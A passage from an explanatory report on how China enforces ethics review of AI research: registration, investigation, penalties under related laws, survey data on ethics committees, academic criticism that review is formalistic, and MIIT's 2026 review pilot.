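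中国科学技术信息研究所 (2023), a state information institute, wrote the platform's user manual (*用户操作手册*) a month before the Measures took effect. The manual describes one procedure for registering committees and another for registering listed projects. Ordinary AI projects have no equivalent procedure. If the food-delivery company's committee approves its rider model, the government may learn about the model from the committee's annual report, but the Measures don't require that report to describe every project. A company that has no committee and never applies for review has nothing to register, so the government can't use the platform to identify developers who ignore the rules.

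The 2026 AI Measures improve this slightly. Service centres must also register and report each year, and MOST must share registration information with the other departments responsible for AI ethics. If the internet regulator gets this information, it could check whether a company filing a chatbot has registered an ethics committee.

Officials can also learn of violations from complaints. Article 46 lets anyone report a violation to the institution or the authorities. The delivery riders, for example, could complain that the company never sought approval, but they would first have to find out. The Measures require committees to publish their procedures but not their decisions. An engineer at the company would know more, but the Measures don't protect people who report violations from retaliation.

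### Who investigates and who can punish

The institution investigates suspected violations first. If an engineer starts a project without approval, the company is supposed to find out what happened and hold the engineer responsible. Under Article 49, if the institution itself or the person in charge of it is under suspicion, the authority directly above it investigates instead. Most private companies probably have no such authority, so the provincial science department would investigate them. Authorities also handle major cases themselves, but they may hear about a case only after the company has decided whether to blame an engineer or its own management.

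Punishment is simpler for publicly funded research, because the body that manages the grant organises the investigation under its own rules. Penalties for a privately funded AI company have to come from other laws, which the 2023 Measures don't name. Article 32 of the 2026 AI Measures, in Geopolitechs' translation, lists four: the Law on Science and Technology Progress, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Data Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law.

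The Law on Science and Technology Progress fits best because its Article 112 covers research that violates ethics. Authorities can order the violator to correct the problem. If the violator received public research money or made unlawful gains, authorities can also end the project, recover the money and confiscate the gains. In serious cases they can publicise the violation and temporarily ban the violator from publicly funded research and from applying for related permits. The article provides for administrative penalties "according to law" but doesn't set a fine. A private laboratory with an unreleased model has no grant to repay and probably no gains to lose, so the main threats are the order, the publicity and the ban.

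The Personal Information Protection Law has much larger penalties, and they apply to private companies. For serious violations, Article 66 allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. However, these fines punish the unlawful handling of personal information. The delivery company could be fined for using riders' location records unlawfully. If it handled the records lawfully and only skipped the ethics review, the fine probably would not apply.

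The Data Security Law has a similar gap. Article 28 requires data processing and the development of new data technology to respect social morality and ethics. Article 45 punishes companies for neglecting their data security duties, but it doesn't cover violations of Article 28. The Cybersecurity Law mainly protects networks and the information on them.

A private AI company risks a large fine if an ethical failure also breaks data or security law, but the penalties for skipping ethics review alone are much weaker. Criminal law may not provide a stronger penalty. He Jiankui went to prison partly for practising medicine without a licence, and there is no obvious equivalent offence for training a model without approval.

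### How many institutions have a proper committee?

The most detailed public figures on compliance come from *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (Xia Ting, Wang Liqi and Ge Haitao, 2026), which surveyed 313 institutions. A research institute of the China Association for Science and Technology, one of the ten bodies that issued the 2023 Measures, funded the study. Between May and July 2024, the people responsible for ethics at each institution filled in one questionnaire on its behalf.

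The survey asked whether institutions had an ethics committee and how large it was. The Measures require at least seven members.

| Type of institution | Number surveyed | Had a committee | Had a committee with at least seven members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical institutions | 53 | 53 (100%) | 53 (100%) |
| Universities | 99 | 86 (86.9%) | 76 (76.8%) |
| Research institutes | 72 | 56 (77.8%) | 47 (65.3%) |
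| Companies | 89 | 17 (19.1%) | 4 (4.5%) |

Only four of the 89 companies had a committee that met the minimum size. Just over half (47) had any internal rules on research ethics, and most of those rules covered experiments on people or animals. Some institutions told Xia and colleagues during fieldwork that review standards were inconsistent, procedures lacked transparency and accountability for violations was still weak.

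Other results were more favourable. Of the 313 institutions, 95.5% assessed the risks of their research, including 84 of the companies, and 88.5% monitored ethical risks, including 67 of the companies. At least 50 companies therefore monitored risks without a committee. This monitoring may be useful, but it leaves the judgment to people inside the company, without the outside member or two-thirds vote that the Measures require. The figures also come from the people in charge of ethics, who have some reason to overstate their own work.

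The survey is weak evidence about AI companies. Xia and colleagues sent it to institutions that had received national grants for biomedical and population health research since 2016, and they don't report separate results for AI. An AI company without that background might be less used to ethics review, although a large one could more easily afford a committee. The survey also ran when the Measures were only five to seven months old, before the 2026 AI Measures existed.

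The 19.1% figure isn't a compliance rate either, because a company needs its own committee only if its research involves sensitive areas. Some of the 89 companies may have had no such research or may have commissioned reviews elsewhere. The small committees are harder to excuse, because the Measures require every committee to have at least seven members. Of the 17 companies that had set up a committee, 13 had fewer than seven members on it.

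Some AI companies have set up committees more recently. The social networking company Soul App founded one for AI ethics and governance on 23 June 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). MIIT had announced the 2026 AI Measures less than three months earlier, but the timing doesn't prove that the rules led to the committee. Soul App's announcement also doesn't show how the committee will treat a project the company badly wants to pursue.

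### Has review become a formality?

Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, argues in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025) that ethics review in China is often formalistic and hollow in practice, and that it struggles to control the ethical risks of AI.

Zhao argues that the scope, standards and procedures of AI ethics review are vague because the system has never settled what the review is for. Review rests on social norms that aren't legally compulsory, so a committee's decision is an ethical judgment about whether a project is reasonable. A committee that treats this judgment as a legal compliance check can complete every form without asking whether the project is reasonable.

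Zhao leaves open whether legal liability can fix formalism. A committee afraid of punishment might just produce more paperwork. Zhao instead proposes separating two bodies that the Measures treat as one under the name "ethics (review) committee". An institution could have a general ethics committee, but the law would require a dedicated review committee only for research in sensitive fields. Review would focus on new ways of using AI, on projects with unusually serious ethical risks, and on high-tech companies that act as gatekeepers. Regulators would then use the results, together with security risk assessments, to decide what controls to impose.

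Zhao's proposal would make review narrower but give its results more weight. A warning from the committee could lead a regulator to act, whereas under the present rules the committee's opinion on an ordinary project can stay inside the company. The proposal would do less to make committees independent, since a company would still have a reason to appoint people who are unlikely to issue warnings.

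The 2026 AI Measures adopt little of this. They give committees more specific criteria, which may reduce the vagueness, but they have no special category for gatekeepers and don't require regulators to base other controls on the results of ordinary reviews. Zhao's criticism predates the measures, so it is not evidence of whether the new criteria have made reviews more serious.

### Refusals and penalties in public

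As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public national total of registered ethics committees and no published expert re-review of an AI project. There also appear to be no known cases of a committee or panel blocking an AI project under the Measures, and no publicly reported penalties against AI developers for breaking them.

The lack of public evidence that a committee has stopped an AI project does not prove that none has. This is partly because committee members have to protect trade secrets, and a company has little reason to announce that its own committee rejected a project. Committees may also persuade researchers to change their plans before a vote, so there would be no refusal to count.

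But confidentiality can't explain the lack of published totals. Since the Measures took effect, institutions have had three annual reporting deadlines, in March 2024, 2025 and 2026. If they complied, MOST should know how many committees exist and how many listed AI projects have passed expert re-review. It could publish these numbers without naming a company, much as the internet regulator has published the number of generative AI services that have completed filing. Penalties also deter most when other companies hear about them.

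### Local rules and the 2026 pilot

Provinces have some freedom to make the system stricter, as Chongqing's review guide does by covering AI activities in general. But Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued the guide as a normative document, so, like the national Measures, it cannot easily create new penalties.

*科技伦理相关政策汇编*, a collection of ethics policies, includes Hunan's rules for managing ethics in projects under its provincial science plan. Provinces can enforce such rules through their control of grants, but that gives them little power over AI companies that fund their own research.

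MIIT's six-month pilot programme, which ended on 30 November 2026, was a more direct attempt to put AI ethics review into practice. MIIT invited provinces with national AI pilot zones to nominate one or two cities each, according to SESEC. The cities were to carry out reviews, set up committees and service centres, and turn what they learned into technical standards. Provincial authorities were to write procedures for expert re-review and conduct at least three re-reviews during the pilot. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) describes the programme as requiring companies and research institutions to review their AI activities.

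The pilot is good evidence that MIIT wants the reviews to happen. MIIT could have left reviews to each company's own committee if it only wanted paperwork, but it planned to check progress every month and use the re-reviews to update the list of high-risk work.

It also suggests that little was happening before. Article 40 of the 2023 Measures required authorities to set up a mechanism for expert re-review from December 2023, but two and a half years later MIIT was still asking provinces that host national AI pilot zones to establish procedures for it. A minimum of three re-reviews in six months is a low target, because the list arguably covers any leading chatbot.

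The pilot's incentives could strengthen or weaken ethics review. Regions that perform well are to receive recognition, publicity and preferential policies and funding. This gives officials a reason to complete reviews and write standards, which are easy to count. But none of the targets in SESEC's summary measures whether a review found a serious problem, and a city hoping to attract AI companies may not want a reputation for refusing their projects.

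No results from the pilot seem to be public yet. In August, MIIT vice-minister Xin Guobin said only that the ministry was organising reviews in several cities, as Chengdu Business Daily (2026) reported in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践*. The cities have to submit summary reports now that the pilot has ended, so the lack of results in early December is little evidence of how it went.

### Do development goals weaken review?

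The 2022 Opinions present better ethics governance as part of achieving self-reliance in science and technology, the official goal of depending less on foreign technology. In November 2026, scholars and officials founded the China Society for the Ethics of Science and Technology, which the Opinions had called for four and a half years earlier. Officials and academics still link ethics governance to self-reliance. Xinhua's *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立* (2026) quotes Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calling ethics governance an important safeguard for this goal.

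The 2026 AI Measures go further than the 2023 Measures in supporting industry. Article 1 of the 2023 Measures gives "responsible innovation" as an aim. Article 1 of the AI Measures adds the healthy development of the AI industry, and a chapter on "services and promotion" comes before the rules on committees and reviews. According to 中国电子报, an electronics industry newspaper, that chapter is meant to give companies the technical tools and standards they lack.

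Sceptics can reasonably argue that, with the industry ministry in charge and expert panels told to consider development needs, everyone involved has a reason to let a promising project continue, even if it carries a serious but uncertain risk. Xin's August briefing is consistent with this argument. It covered computing capacity, open-source models and plans for advanced training chips, and mentioned the ethics pilot only in passing.

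Supporting innovation and preventing harm can, however, be joint aims, and the texts present them that way. In CSET's translation, Article 3 of the 2023 Measures calls for "the unity of advancing innovation and preventing risks" and for researchers to treat uncertainties with caution. Liu Junrong, the medical ethicist quoted earlier, told 张 that ethics should be a "navigator" for technology rather than a brake. The lower compliance costs that MIIT promises can also strengthen review, because a small company is more likely to seek a review it can afford.

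I'd expect the two aims to fit together best when harm would also hurt the developer.

A company has its own reasons to fix a hiring tool that discriminates, because the tool could drive away customers. Ethics and development goals conflict more sharply when most of the harm would fall on other people, or when a delay would let a competitor get ahead. The stated goals don't show which would take priority in those cases. A committee's refusal to approve a commercially important model would be much better evidence, but no such case is public.

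Vague criteria make the conflict easier to avoid, because a committee under pressure can usually find that a project serves both aims. According to Science and Technology Daily's *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026), Jiang said at the new society's first conference that science ethics lacks action rather than consensus, and that its principles are hard to apply without concrete measures. Jiang wants markets, society and citizens to share the work of governance while the government takes charge of the most important prohibitions. The re-review lists contain no such prohibitions, since every project on them can go ahead if the committee and the experts approve it.
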